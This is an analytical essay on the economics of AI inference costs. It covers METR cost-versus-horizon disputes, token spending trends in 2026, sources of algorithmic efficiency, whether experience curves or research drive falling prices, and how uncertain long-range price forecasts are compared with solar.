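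The disagreement is largely about what C means. METR's chart shows the spending limit per task, and a run that exceeds the limit counts as a failure. Most successful runs cost far less than the limit. GPT-5's successes on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, but its horizon on the chart reaches that range only with a limit above $10 per task.

Longer tasks need the higher spending limit. METR estimates the horizon by fitting one curve to results on tasks of every length, so a success on an eight-hour task raises the estimate even if the model's horizon is only two hours. Suppose a model can do a 1.6-hour task for $1.50 and a four-hour task for $20. Raising the limit from $5 to $20 lets it complete some of the four-hour tasks, which lifts its fitted horizon to 1.6 hours. Ord's method divides $20 by 1.6 and gives $12.50 an hour, but the 1.6-hour task costs 94 cents an hour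 and the four-hour task costs $5 an hour.

By the reply's estimate, this mismatch overstates hourly costs by a factor of 9 to 64. An error that varies this much between models could create or hide a trend, so Ord's chart is a poor guide to both the level and the direction of costs.

The reply also reports results with spending capped at various fractions of the human cost, counting only the tasks a model could complete within the cap. The horizon still doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, even with a cap of one thirty-second of the human cost. If high spending had been driving the trend, the cap should have slowed it.

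The cost per task of frontier agents can soar even if it stays at 3% of the cost of human labour, because the agents take on longer tasks. If the horizon doubles every three months, it grows 16-fold in a year, and so does the cost of paying a person to do a task of that length. If human labour costs $120 an hour, an agent would cost $3.60 for a one-hour task and about $58 for a 16-hour task a year later.

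The 3% figure has weaknesses of its own, the main one being that it counts only successes. Models probably succeed more often on tasks that happen to be easy and cheap for them, while a company pays for every attempt. If a model succeeds with probability p, a company that keeps trying until one attempt works can expect to pay

c(success) + c(failure) × (1 − p) / p.

At the 50% horizon, this is the cost of one success plus the cost of one failure. If a failed run costs 10% as much as human labour, the total is 13%. Someone also has to check each attempt for failure. If each check takes a tenth as long as doing the task, two attempts bring the total to 33%. Retrying also doesn't help on tasks that the model fails every time.

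The reply does test for some of this. Including failed runs raised the median costs of the early reasoning models (o1-preview, o1 and o3) but made little difference to most others. Models also remained much cheaper than humans at the 80% horizon, where they complete most tasks, although o1-preview and o1 were notably more expensive there.

The costs in the reply are also estimates. METR recorded only total tokens for most runs, so the calculation assumes that half were input and half were output. But input made up 99% of agents' tokens on OpenRouter in October 2026, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), and input is much cheaper than output. If METR's runs were similar, the true costs would be lower than 3%. Differences in the software METR used to run the models could make the estimates too high or too low, and benchmark tasks may suit AI better than ordinary work does.

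The reply's evidence on the direction of costs is stronger because it uses what runs actually cost and covers newer models. Ord's calculation is more relevant to a company deciding what spending limit an agent needs to reach its full advertised horizon. Even his highest figure, $350 an hour for o3, might not delay adoption for long. That is almost three times the cost of an engineer, but if it fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year, like the cost of a fixed benchmark score, it would match the engineer's wage within six to eight months. However, nobody has shown that long tasks get cheaper as quickly as benchmark questions.

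### Total bills in 2026

When the price of a token halves, a company's bill falls only if it uses less than twice as many tokens. Until early 2026, use grew much faster than prices fell. Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown* reports that the average business on its platform spent 13 times as much on tokens in January 2026 as a year earlier.

Some companies then imposed limits. Uber capped its employees' use after it spent its annual budget for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in four months, according to Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* (2026). Amazon shut down an internal ranking of token use after employees ran pointless tasks to climb it. The tokens used on these tasks add to measured demand but have no value to the buyer.

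Phillips reports that spending on Ramp was flat in August and September, and the heaviest users followed a similar pattern. In the top 1% of firms, monthly AI spending per employee peaked at $9,873 in July, fell 13% in August and recovered to $9,568 in September. SaaStr estimates that Anthropic's revenue grew only 3% to 4% a month in August and September, after much faster growth in the spring.

After the flat spell, total AI spending rose 1.65% in October to a new peak, and the top 1% spent about $10,200 per employee, as Ramp's lead economist reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026). The average price per million tokens fell 21% in about the same month. If the spending and price figures cover the same purchases, businesses used about 29% more tokens (1.0165 / 0.79 = 1.29) for 1.65% more money.

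OpenRouter's records show a similar change after much faster initial growth. Between early January and late November 2026, its customers' use of paid tokens grew 52-fold and the average price fell 84%, so spending grew 8.4-fold. Since early October, weekly spending has not kept pace with token use.

Agents account for much of the extra use. In October, an average request from an agent contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a request from a person. In November, tokens cost 12 cents per million for agents and 41 cents for people, largely because agents reread so much stored text. At those sizes and prices, a request from an agent costs about one cent, which is about seven times as much as a request from a person despite the lower price per token.

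Ramp's customers, like OpenRouter's, do not represent the whole economy. They are more often start-ups and technology companies, and 1% of them account for 80% of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. The median firm spends about $16 per employee a month. Total spending can therefore level off because of a few hundred heavy users, even while AI spreads steadily among the other customers.

Heavy users also still pay for the best models. Frontier models received 69.5% of spending on Ramp in October, slightly more than in September, though their share of tokens had slipped from 53% in August to 45%. Kharazian's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that some companies now set a cheaper model as the default for all staff. Many buyers seem to want the most capable AI for part of their work and an adequate model for the rest.

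### Which measure answers which question

Every watt of solar power does the same job, so buyers don't have to choose between a cheaper watt and a more capable one. The price per watt therefore describes the newest product as well as the cheapest. When that price falls, buyers install more watts, and their total spending can rise without anyone paying more for better electricity.

Cameras are a closer comparison to AI than solar panels are, because professional models stayed expensive long after ordinary ones became cheap. But once extra pixels stopped improving most people's pictures, few buyers had a reason to pay for the highest resolution. A more capable AI model can still do work that its predecessor could not, which gives some customers a reason to keep upgrading.

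| Question | Measure | Measured change |
|---|---|---|
| What does last year's performance cost now? | Fixed-capability price | Falls 5-fold to 10-fold a year (Gundlach and colleagues) |
| What does the best available result cost? | Frontier cost | Rises 3-fold to 18-fold a year, to November 2025 (Gundlach and colleagues) |
| What must a developer spend to train the next record holder? | Training cost | Rises about 2-fold (Poleg) to 3.5-fold (Epoch AI) a year |
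| Is an agent cheaper than a person? | Cost relative to human labour | About 3% for successful runs, with no upward trend |
| What will customers spend in total? | Price multiplied by use | Up 8.4-fold on OpenRouter in 2026, but nearly flat on Ramp from August to October |

For work that AI can already do, such as answering routine customer questions, Seba's method requires the fixed-capability price curve. Work that no model can yet do reliably has no price to extrapolate. The steep decline can begin only once a model succeeds, and the starting price may be above the human wage.

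## Why AI gets cheaper, and whether volume is the cause

The cost of reaching a given score on an AI benchmark has fallen much faster than the price of computation, so most of the decline must have other causes. Gundlach and colleagues divide the decline among better hardware, stronger competition, and a remainder that they attribute to algorithmic efficiency, the performance a developer gets from a given amount of computation. They estimate that the remainder accounts for a roughly threefold fall in cost each year, more than either hardware or competition does.

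### How the split works

Competition should keep the prices of open-weight models close to the cost of running them, so Gundlach and colleagues attribute the fall in those prices to technical progress. They divide the yearly rate of decline by the yearly gain in hardware price-performance to find the contribution of better algorithms. To find the effect of competition, they divide the rate of decline among closed models by the rate among open-weight models.

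They treat Rahman's hardware figure as a 30% yearly fall in cost, a factor of 1.43 (1/0.7), but Rahman found that a dollar buys 30% more performance each year, a factor of 1.3. The table below uses 1.3, which raises the algorithmic factor from about 3.2 to about 3.5. Their published tables give no separate rate for closed models, so the competition factors here are the decline across all models divided by the decline among open-weight models.

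| Benchmark | Total yearly fall in cost | Competition | Hardware | Algorithmic efficiency (remainder) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 1.15 | 1.3 | 3.5 |
| AIME | 11.7-fold | 2.5 | 1.3 | 3.6 |

On a logarithmic scale, algorithmic efficiency accounts for about three-quarters of the price decline on GPQA Diamond and half on AIME. Competition accounts for 9% on GPQA Diamond and 37% on AIME.

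The estimates are uncertain. With Gundlach and colleagues' own hardware figure, the 90% interval for the algorithmic factor on GPQA Diamond runs from 1.5 to 6.8. The result also depends on counting only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. Across all open-weight models, the cost of reaching a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year, which hardware alone could explain. Gundlach and colleagues point out that many developers aim for speed or other abilities instead of a cheap benchmark score. The threefold figure therefore applies to the best-value models rather than typical ones.

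The method also assumes that open-weight and closed models improve at the same technical pace. If closed developers were improving faster in the training methods that help with mathematics, the table would count their technical lead as competition. That could explain why the competition factor is so much larger on AIME.

Estimates for one company suggest that margins can also rise. Wing VC's *Who Makes Money When Inference Gets 10x Cheaper?* (2026) cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Anthropic's margin on inference rose from about 38% to about 70% in a year. At those margins, Anthropic's prices went from 1.6 times its costs to 3.3 times, so its costs must have fallen by about twice the factor that its prices did.

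Gundlach and colleagues compare their threefold yearly figure with a measurement by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, who found that energy efficiency rose 3.1-fold from 2023 to 2025 with hardware held constant. That is only about 1.8-fold a year. Energy use and price are different measures, but the comparison supports the threefold estimate less than it first appears to.

### Smaller models and partly active models

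The rest of the fall in cost comes from several unrelated techniques. The investment firm a16z made this point in 2024, contrasting AI with personal computers, which got cheaper largely because transistors kept shrinking. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) lists smaller models, lower numerical precision, better software and improved training among the causes.

Smaller models cost less to run because generating a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations for each parameter in use. A model with 20 billion parameters therefore needs about a twentieth of the arithmetic of one with 400 billion. According to Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models*, response time grows with the square root of model size, so a model a quarter as large also responds in about half the time.

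Distillation is one way to make a small model good enough. A developer trains a large model, has it answer many prompts, and adjusts the small model's parameters until its answers resemble the large model's. A developer with full access to the large model can also train the small one on the probability the large model assigns to every possible next token. For example, the large model might give "Canberra" a 90% chance of completing a sentence about Australia's capital, "Sydney" 6% and "banana" almost none. These probabilities provide more information than the word "Canberra" alone, because they also show that "Sydney" is a more plausible mistake than "banana".

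Distillation requires somebody to have paid for the large model first. Once a model reaches a given score, other developers can imitate it, which may help explain why the cost of achieving that score falls fastest just afterwards.

A mixture-of-experts model can be large and still need relatively little arithmetic per token. Many of its layers contain parallel blocks of parameters, called experts. A small component called a router scores the experts and activates only a few for each token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion, or 5.5%, for any one token. The operator still needs enough memory for all 671 billion, so the technique works best with enough traffic to keep all the experts in use.

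Gundlach and colleagues found that, among open-weight models, mixture-of-experts designs offered the best value at medium and high performance. Dense models, which use every parameter for every token, were cheaper at the lowest performance levels. The mixture-of-experts models tended to be newer, so other improvements may explain part of their advantage.

Du makes the stronger claim that the mixture-of-experts design explains why American models cost 63 times as much to train as Chinese ones. Du's evidence is that the price of a unit of computation did not differ significantly between the two countries. That makes cheap computation a less likely explanation, but Chinese developers may also have trained smaller models or counted fewer of their costs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates from earlier studies that mixture-of-experts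 designs reduce training computation about twofold, far too little to explain a 63-fold gap.

### Fewer bits and fuller chips

Storing each parameter at lower precision takes less memory and reduces the data that has to be moved. At 16 bits each, 70 billion parameters fill 140 gigabytes, which is too much for a single H100. At 4 bits they fill 35 gigabytes. To convert them, software divides the parameters into small groups and rounds each parameter to one of the 16 values that 4 bits can represent. If a group ranges from −0.8 to 0.8, those values are about 0.11 apart, so rounding changes a parameter by at most about 0.05. Developers limit the effect of these errors by keeping the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. The saving can't continue for long, because going from 16 bits to 4 takes two halvings and two more would leave a single bit.

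Better serving software gets more tokens from the same chip, mainly through batching, which means answering many requests at once. The chip can then read the model's active parameters from memory once for the whole batch, so the cost per token is roughly

F / B + v

where F is the cost of reading the parameters, B is the number of requests in the batch, and v is the cost of the extra work for each request. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites an experiment with the medical model WiNGPT in which raising the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 48 cut the cost by a factor of 2.6. In the formula, that result implies that F is about 23 times v. Even an unlimited number of requests would then reduce the cost by only about another third.

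Batching lowers the cost per token when traffic is higher. This is an economy of scale, which depends on current volume, whereas Wright's law relates cost to cumulative output, which cannot fall. If half the customers left, batches would shrink and the cost per token would rise again, however many tokens the company had already generated.

### The case for Wright's law

Some investors and AI executives argue that accumulated use makes AI cheaper. Cathie Wood, who runs the investment company ARK Invest, applied Wright's law to AI on a panel recorded in the Milken Institute's *Manias, Panics, and Crashes* (2026). Using a measure that combines hardware and software, she said costs fall 54% with each cumulative doubling. Metavert's *Moore's Law vs Wright's Law* calls AI inference perhaps the steepest experience curve in history and links falling prices to growth in cumulative inference.

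In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026), OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, describes a cycle in which computing power leads to better models, better models attract customers, and customers' payments buy more computing power and research. OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, while its annualised revenue rose from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. Revenue per gigawatt stayed at roughly $10 billion, which fits Friar's account but doesn't show what happened to the cost of an answer.

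*The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026) adds that products generate "more demand, usage, and learning", which OpenAI uses to improve its system. Engineers see which requests waste computation, and usage records can guide further training. Large volumes also justify custom hardware, as they did for Hesai's lidar chips. OpenAI has designed its own inference chip, Jalapeño, which it says delivered more peak output per kilowatt than the commercial systems it was compared with.

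These mechanisms are plausible, but falling prices also increase use. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "lower prices lead to much more use" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Friar likewise expects cheaper AI to make more kinds of work worthwhile. Nordhaus's objection to learning rates therefore also applies to AI.

### An illustrative learning rate

OpenRouter's records can be used to calculate a learning rate for AI, but only as a rough illustration. Zhang and colleagues found that weekly volume grew from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, which is 13.7 doublings in about 2.7 years. Weekly volume has to stand in for cumulative output, which isn't available for the whole market. The two double equally fast when volume grows at a steady percentage rate.

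Zhang and colleagues' hedonic index, which holds quality constant, fell by 71% a year. Over 2.67 years that leaves 3.7% of the original price:

0.29^2.67 = 0.037

0.037^(1/13.7) = 0.79

The price therefore fell about 21% with each doubling of volume, close to the 20% of Swanson's law. Other reasonable choices of data give very different results. The second column of learning rates below uses the total capacity of AI chips instead of tokens. Epoch AI estimates that this capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year.

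| Price measure | Yearly fall | Learning rate, output in tokens | Learning rate, output in computing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average price paid per token | 17% | 4% | 10% |
| Hedonic index | 71% | 21% | 51% |
| Tenfold yearly fall in the cost of a fixed score | 90% | 36% | 74% |

The learning rate can range from 4% to 74%, depending on the units. Wood's 54% and the 21% would both fit the same price record if her measure of output grows about as fast as chip capacity.

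The 21% learning rate also combines a quality-adjusted price with a token count that isn't adjusted for quality. The average price fell by 17% a year and the quality-adjusted (hedonic) index by 71%, so the quality of the average token must have risen about 2.9-fold a year (0.83/0.29). Counting that improvement as extra output lowers the learning rate to about 17%. Much of the growth in tokens comes from agents rereading stored text, and engineers probably learn less from this than from the same number of new requests.

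Even if the 21% figure were stable, it would not show that volume caused the decline. By Sahal's identity, the calculation would give the same answer if research alone had cut prices by 71% a year.

Some writers also confuse the yearly fall in price with the learning rate, which is the fall for each doubling of cumulative volume. The blogger Huijzer, for example, estimated that AI prices had fallen by 77% a year and called this AI's learning rate. At OpenRouter's rate of growth, that is a fall of about 25% per doubling.

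### Research and larger training runs

Research, rather than volume, could explain why AI gets cheaper. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to identify which discoveries had made training more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern components from a small language model, one or several at a time, and measured how much more computation it needed to perform equally well. They also trained models of different sizes to see whether the savings grew with scale.

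At small scale, all the tested changes together reduced the required computation by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. An earlier study by Ho and colleagues estimated a 22,000-fold total gain over the same years.

Two discoveries explain most of the gap, because their benefits grow with the size of the training run. The larger was the switch from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, to the Transformer (2017), which can process a whole passage at once during training. The other was a better balance between the number of parameters and the amount of training text. For training runs at 2023 scale, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues estimate savings of 352-fold from the Transformer, 3.7-fold from the better balance and 2.6-fold from everything else they counted, or about 3,360-fold in total. The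 first two account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

The reason is mathematical. Suppose the old method's error falls in proportion to C^(−p) as computation C increases, and the new method's error falls in proportion to C^(−q), with q larger than p. The computation saved by switching then grows in proportion to

C^(1 − p/q).

If p/q is 0.7, each tenfold increase in computation doubles the saving. A company that trains larger and larger models will therefore record steady "algorithmic progress" for years after the discovery, even if its researchers find nothing new. The computation used to train notable models has grown about fourfold a year, so Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues suggest that larger training runs, rather than the passage of time, may explain most of the measured gains.

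The 3,360-fold figure is an extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than leading models, so a small error in p or q becomes a large one when extrapolated that far. The study also stops in 2023 and measures savings in training, not inference. Model size grows roughly with the square root of training computation, so a 3,360-fold saving in training would make inference about 58 times cheaper, or 1.4-fold a year over eleven years. Gundlach and colleagues found a much faster decline for inference, threefold a year. Distillation, lower precision and better serving software could explain the difference.

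Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, measures progress against research effort instead of tokens sold. Efficiency grew by 0.92 a year in logarithmic terms and research staff by 0.86, so

0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07.

Each doubling of cumulative research effort thus came with a 2.1-fold gain in efficiency. This is an experience curve with research in place of output, and like the output version, it can't establish cause, because it rests on a ratio of two growth rates. The 95% range for that ratio is 0.45 to 2.52, mainly because estimates of efficiency growth differ about tenfold.

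The two explanations also overlap, because customers' payments fund research. Friar's *The work now within reach* says revenue from growing use pays for the next generation of research and infrastructure. But investors also paid for part of Anthropic's work in 2025, when its spending on training and inference exceeded its revenue. Research can therefore speed up because investors expect future sales, or slow down because they lose confidence, even if customers' token use doesn't change.

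### Scaling laws are not experience curves

A scaling law describes how a model's performance improves when a developer spends more computation on training it. For language models, researchers usually measure performance by the loss, which is lower when the model predicts the next token better:

loss = L₀ + a · C^(−b)

Here L₀ is a floor that no amount of computation can lower, and a and b are constants estimated from experiments. On logarithmic axes, the amount above the floor forms a straight line, as Wright's law does. The two curves are easy to confuse because both have an exponent called b.

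An experience curve tracks the cost of the same product as methods change over the years, whereas a scaling law measures how much a model improves with more computation when the method stays fixed. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues measured a scaling exponent of 0.093, which means that doubling the computation cuts the loss above its floor by only 6%, and halving that loss takes about 1,700 times as much computation. An earlier study with different data found an exponent of 0.154, at which halving it would take about 90 times as much. Adding computation in this way doesn't make an existing level of performance cheaper. That requires a better method, a lower price for computation, or using the large model to train a smaller one.

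Computation is also not the only input to research. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, model research output as

Y = A · K^0.2 · L^0.8

where K is computing power, L is the number of researchers and A is their productivity. They took the exponents from the share of spending that research organisations devote to pay. If computing power doubles every two years, it grows 32-fold in ten, but 32^0.2 is only 2. That matches the rate at which AI papers and patents have doubled. Scores on AI benchmarks improved considerably faster, possibly because AI took a growing share of the world's computing power. The model fits slow measures of research better than recent AI progress, but it shows why much more computation need not bring equally large gains in knowledge.

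### AI that helps to make AI cheaper

AI models now do some of the research that lowers the cost of running them. OpenAI reports that its model GPT-5.6 Sol analyses customer traffic, finds where work is unevenly spread across chips, and tests new ways of distributing it. The company says the load-balancing changes alone "dramatically reduced" the cost of serving its models. It also used the model to make the calculation behind each token more efficient.

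This example is hard to assign to either explanation. The traffic records come from serving customers, which is consistent with Wright's law, but finding the improvement took experiments, and an AI model did much of the work. OpenAI doesn't compare the result with what its engineers would have achieved without the model.

The Rundown AI reports that experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but computing capacity grew as well, so the increase can't be credited to AI agents alone. People also had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

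If AI speeds up research, falling costs could lead to further declines. Cheaper inference would let a company run more automated researchers on the same chips, and those researchers could make inference cheaper still. In Tadepalli's model, this process can keep accelerating without more chips or staff only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles efficiency. The estimate of 2.1-fold is just above that threshold. The share of research tasks that AI can do must also grow fast enough. Both conditions held in 49% of the simulations, but Tadepalli cautions that this isn't the probability of such an acceleration, because the data are weak and the model leaves out the computation needed for experiments.

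That omission could matter a great deal. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only developers with enough training computation to use them. Automated researchers might then find improvements quickly but have to wait for more chips before the improvements helped.

### How to tell learning from research

If companies cut costs mainly through what they learn from serving customers, a model should get cheaper the longer they run it. Zhang and colleagues found that the prices of models already on sale fell by only 14% a year, while the price of a fixed level of quality fell by 71%. On a logarithmic scale, the first decline is about an eighth of the second. The rest came from new models, which points towards research and development.

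List prices are an imperfect guide to cost. Zhang and colleagues also tracked what the cheapest independent hosts charged for models of similar size, as a rough measure of serving costs. These prices helped predict which models were expensive, but not when a given model's price changed. Companies may have kept the savings on old models as profit, and engineers may have used what they learned from old models to design new ones.

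DeepSeek is further evidence against a simple experience curve in which each company's costs fall with its own volume. In January 2025 it offered a leading model at about a tenth of the usual inference cost, according to *Photons = Tokens*, although it had served far fewer customers than OpenAI. Its engineers relied on an efficient design and low-precision arithmetic. But they could also learn from other companies' published work, so the case doesn't rule out learning across the industry.

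Comparing independent hosts would be a better test. Many of them run the same open-weight model on the same chips, but some have handled far more requests than others. If the more experienced hosts have lower costs even when batch sizes are equal, they have probably learned something from volume. The difference is only an economy of scale if it disappears once batch sizes match. This test would require the hosts' actual costs, which they rarely publish.

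The strongest evidence would come from a change in use unrelated to cost, like the military orders that Lafond and colleagues studied. For example, a company might lose a large customer for legal reasons while its research budget and staff stayed the same. If its costs then fell more slowly than its rivals', volume mattered. A chip shortage wouldn't work as a test, because it limits both research experiments and the service provided to customers.

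## How far ahead the curves can be projected

Nobody has separated the effect of volume on AI prices from that of research and competition, so a forecaster has to project the price trend without knowing what sustains it. The record is also short, with most AI price studies covering only two or three years, whereas Farmer and Lafond had 33 yearly changes for solar modules.

### Three yearly changes against thirty-three

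In Farmer and Lafond's model, the variance of the error in a forecast τ years ahead, made from m yearly changes, is proportional to τ + τ²/m. The first term comes from future shocks and the second from uncertainty about the trend. For a forecast ten years ahead, AI's three yearly changes give 10 + 100/3, or about 43, and solar's 33 give 10 + 100/33, or about 13. Uncertainty about the trend makes up about three-quarters of the variance for AI and about a quarter for solar. If AI prices were only as volatile as solar prices, the typical error for AI would be √(43/13), or about 1.8, times as large as for solar.

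This comparison assumes that the forecaster knows the volatility. With three yearly changes, the forecaster has to estimate it from those three numbers, and if they are similar by chance, the technology will look much steadier than it is. That is why the expected squared error is infinite with so little data. The forecaster can still calculate a 95% range, but it extends 4.3 typical errors either side of the central forecast, compared with 2.0 for the longer record. This makes the ten-year range for AI about 3.9 times as wide as the range for solar on a logarithmic scale.

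Equal volatility is also a generous assumption, because faster-improving technologies have more erratic costs. Farmer and Lafond fitted a curve to this relationship:

K = 0.51 · r^0.72

where r is the yearly logarithmic decline and K is the volatility. For a price that falls tenfold a year, r is 2.3 and K is about 0.92, six times solar's 0.15. The table shows the factor by which a forecast would typically miss, treating volatility as known and shocks as independent.

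| Years ahead | Solar modules, 33 yearly changes | AI falling tenfold a year, 3 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 29 |
| 10 | 1.7 | about 440 |

The AI column extrapolates well beyond the data. DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in the sample, had an r of only 0.84, and its measured volatility was almost twice what the curve predicts. The AI errors could therefore be even larger.

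Even so, the direction of AI prices is less uncertain than their level. In the central forecast, AI prices fall 100,000-fold over five years, and if they end up higher than forecast by a typical error, they still fall about 3,400-fold. Solar module prices fall about 40% in the central five-year forecast, but only 13% with a typical error in the same direction. All of this holds only if AI prices keep the same underlying trend, which three years of data can't establish.

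### Why weekly prices don't lengthen the record

Zhang and colleagues' weekly OpenRouter data contain far more points than a yearly series, but more points within the same three years hardly improve the estimate of the trend. Farmer and Lafond estimate it as the average change in log price, and when the changes are added up, all the intermediate prices cancel:

estimated trend = (last log price − first log price) / number of years.

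Dividing the years into weeks gives the same result. If each year's shock is the sum of 52 independent weekly shocks, each weekly shock has a variance of K²/52. Three years contain 156 weekly changes, so the variance of the estimated weekly trend is K²/(52 × 156). Projecting that trend 520 weeks ahead multiplies the variance by 520², which gives 100K²/3, the same as the yearly figure.

Weekly data help to estimate volatility only if weekly changes resemble many small independent shocks. In that case, the 156 changes in a three-year record reduce the correction for unknown volatility from infinity to about 1%. AI prices don't behave that way. List prices rarely change, and a new model can cut the price of a given ability several-fold in a day. The measured volatility therefore depends on the few large jumps in the record.

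### A $50,000 task

Epoch AI illustrates its estimate of a 5-fold to 10-fold yearly fall in price with a hypothetical task. The first AI able to copy the web interface of a complex economic model perfectly does so for $50,000. If the fastest declines continue, at 10-fold a year, the price is $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. The table applies measured rates to the same task, from the 1.7-fold fall in Zhu's index to Epoch AI's 10-fold.

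| Yearly fall | Total fall over five years | Price after two years | Price after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | 14-fold | $17,300 | $3,500 |
| 3-fold | about 240-fold | $5,600 | $206 |
| 5-fold | about 3,100-fold | $2,000 | $16 |
| 10-fold | 100,000-fold | $500 | $0.50 |

Careful studies support every rate in the table for some definition of the price, yet the projected results differ by a factor of 35 after two years and 7,000 after five.

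Epoch AI's example is sensible mainly because it covers a short period. With three yearly changes and the volatility used above, a typical error puts the $500 estimate anywhere from about $90 to $2,700. The example also assumes that a rate measured on benchmarks applies to a long piece of practical work, and it omits the cost of checking the result. However, it starts at a favourable moment, since newly reached abilities get cheaper fastest. If the task's cost falls tenfold a year for two years and then at Roodman's slower rate of 4.7-fold a year for the next three, the task ends up costing about $4.80 instead of 50 cents.

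### What could slow the decline

Smaller models have been one of the main sources of savings, but Epoch AI expects models to lose general ability below some unknown minimum size. If a task now needs 30 billion active parameters and the minimum is 3 billion, shrinking the model can cut costs by at most another factor of ten. Developers have also trained models to reason more concisely, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. That saving is limited too, because the model still has to generate every token of the answer.

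If such savings ran out, the hardware trend would remain. A yearly gain of 30% to 49% in performance per dollar makes computation 4 to 7 times cheaper in five years, a much slower decline than that in the price of a fixed level of AI capability.

Electricity is a small part of the cost today. If an H100, with its share of the server and cooling, draws 1.3 kilowatts, then at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour its electricity costs 13 cents an hour, or about 5% of the $2.74 rent in October 2026. If all the other costs fell tenfold and the electricity bill stayed the same, the hourly cost would fall only sevenfold. Another tenfold fall in the other costs would reduce it by a further factor of 2.5. Better algorithms and more efficient chips reduce the energy needed for each answer, so electricity would slow the decline without setting a fixed minimum price.

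Competition can lower prices much faster, but only for a while. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) lists the cuts of the preceding summer and autumn. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Luna on 26 June at $1 per million input tokens and cut the price to 20 cents on 30 July. The cost of running the model is unlikely to have fallen fivefold in five weeks. Woolf points out that at the old price it would have offered less performance for the money than DeepSeek V4 Pro. Other cuts had a technical cause as well. Anthropic said that its new Opus 5.5 had a lower price because it needed less computation than Opus 5.

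If a company with a 70% gross margin cut that margin to zero, its price would fall 3.3-fold, which is about six months' progress on a curve that falls tenfold a year. A forecaster who mistakes this one-time gain for part of the trend can make a much larger error. On AIME mathematics problems, Gundlach and colleagues' figures imply that competition contributed a factor of 2.5 to a total yearly price fall of 11.7-fold. Over five years, the total rate projects to a 220,000-fold fall, compared with 2,200-fold when competition's contribution is removed.

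Some customers may already pay less than it costs to serve them. *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall* (Morales, 2026) reports that a $200 ChatGPT subscription could cover up to $14,000 of use at the prices OpenAI charges developers. Even if those prices were 3.3 times OpenAI's costs, a customer who used the whole allowance would cost more than $4,000 to serve. Most subscribers use far less, so this doesn't show that subscriptions lose money overall.

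GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's programming assistant, is a clearer case of a subsidised price ending. Microsoft reportedly lost more than $20 a month on the average subscriber and up to $80 on some heavy users, according to 许 in *补贴→Token计费→降价！OpenAI打响价格战，Token经济学拐点将至？*. In June 2026 Microsoft switched Copilot to charging by the token, so a $19 monthly fee now buys $19 of use. Some users calculated that a single session with an agent could cost $30 to $40.

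Company-wide losses are harder to interpret. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic had a net loss of $23.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That loss includes the cost of developing new models, so it doesn't show that Anthropic sells tokens for less than they cost to generate. Anthropic also expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, mostly on infrastructure. These commitments could push prices up, because the company needs more revenue to meet them, or down, because once it has paid for chips, it gains from selling their output at any price above the cost of running them.

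### What could keep the decline going

Developers still have several ways to save computation. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once, which is faster than generating them one by one. Epoch AI describes a steady stream of such improvements. The overall trend can continue even if none of them lasts, provided researchers keep finding replacements.

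Replacements tend to get harder to find. Tadepalli notes that AI researchers have already used up some easy gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data. Automated research could make up for this by increasing the effort that goes into the search. In Tadepalli's model, with chips and human staff held fixed, each doubling of cumulative research effort eventually changes the pace of progress by a factor of

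2^(r − 1)

where r is the smaller of two returns: the efficiency ratio, which Tadepalli puts at 1.07, and a capability return of 3.45, which measures how fast AI becomes able to do more of the research itself. With r at 1.07, the pace rises by only 5% per doubling, so progress stays close to a steady exponential. At the low end of the 95% range for efficiency, 0.45, the pace falls by about a third with each doubling. At the high end, 2.52, it almost triples, as long as capability keeps up.

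The data can't yet distinguish between these outcomes. In Tadepalli's simulations, acceleration became self-sustaining in none of the runs with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. A forecast that automated research will speed up the price decline therefore depends largely on the rate of efficiency growth, which is poorly measured.

### Solar forecasts that expected too little

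Past forecasts of solar costs are a reason not to assume that a steep decline must soon end. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) examined 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of installing solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. Nine teams made these projections using integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, the energy system and the climate and inform international climate policy.

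| | Yearly fall | Total fall over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Average projection | 2.6% | 23% |
| Upper limit of all projections | 6% | 46% |
| Actual cost | 15% | 80% |

The International Energy Agency's projections also overestimated costs and underestimated deployment. These organisations call their results projections under stated assumptions, not forecasts, but even the scenarios with the strongest climate policies and the fastest innovation projected costs well above the historical trend.

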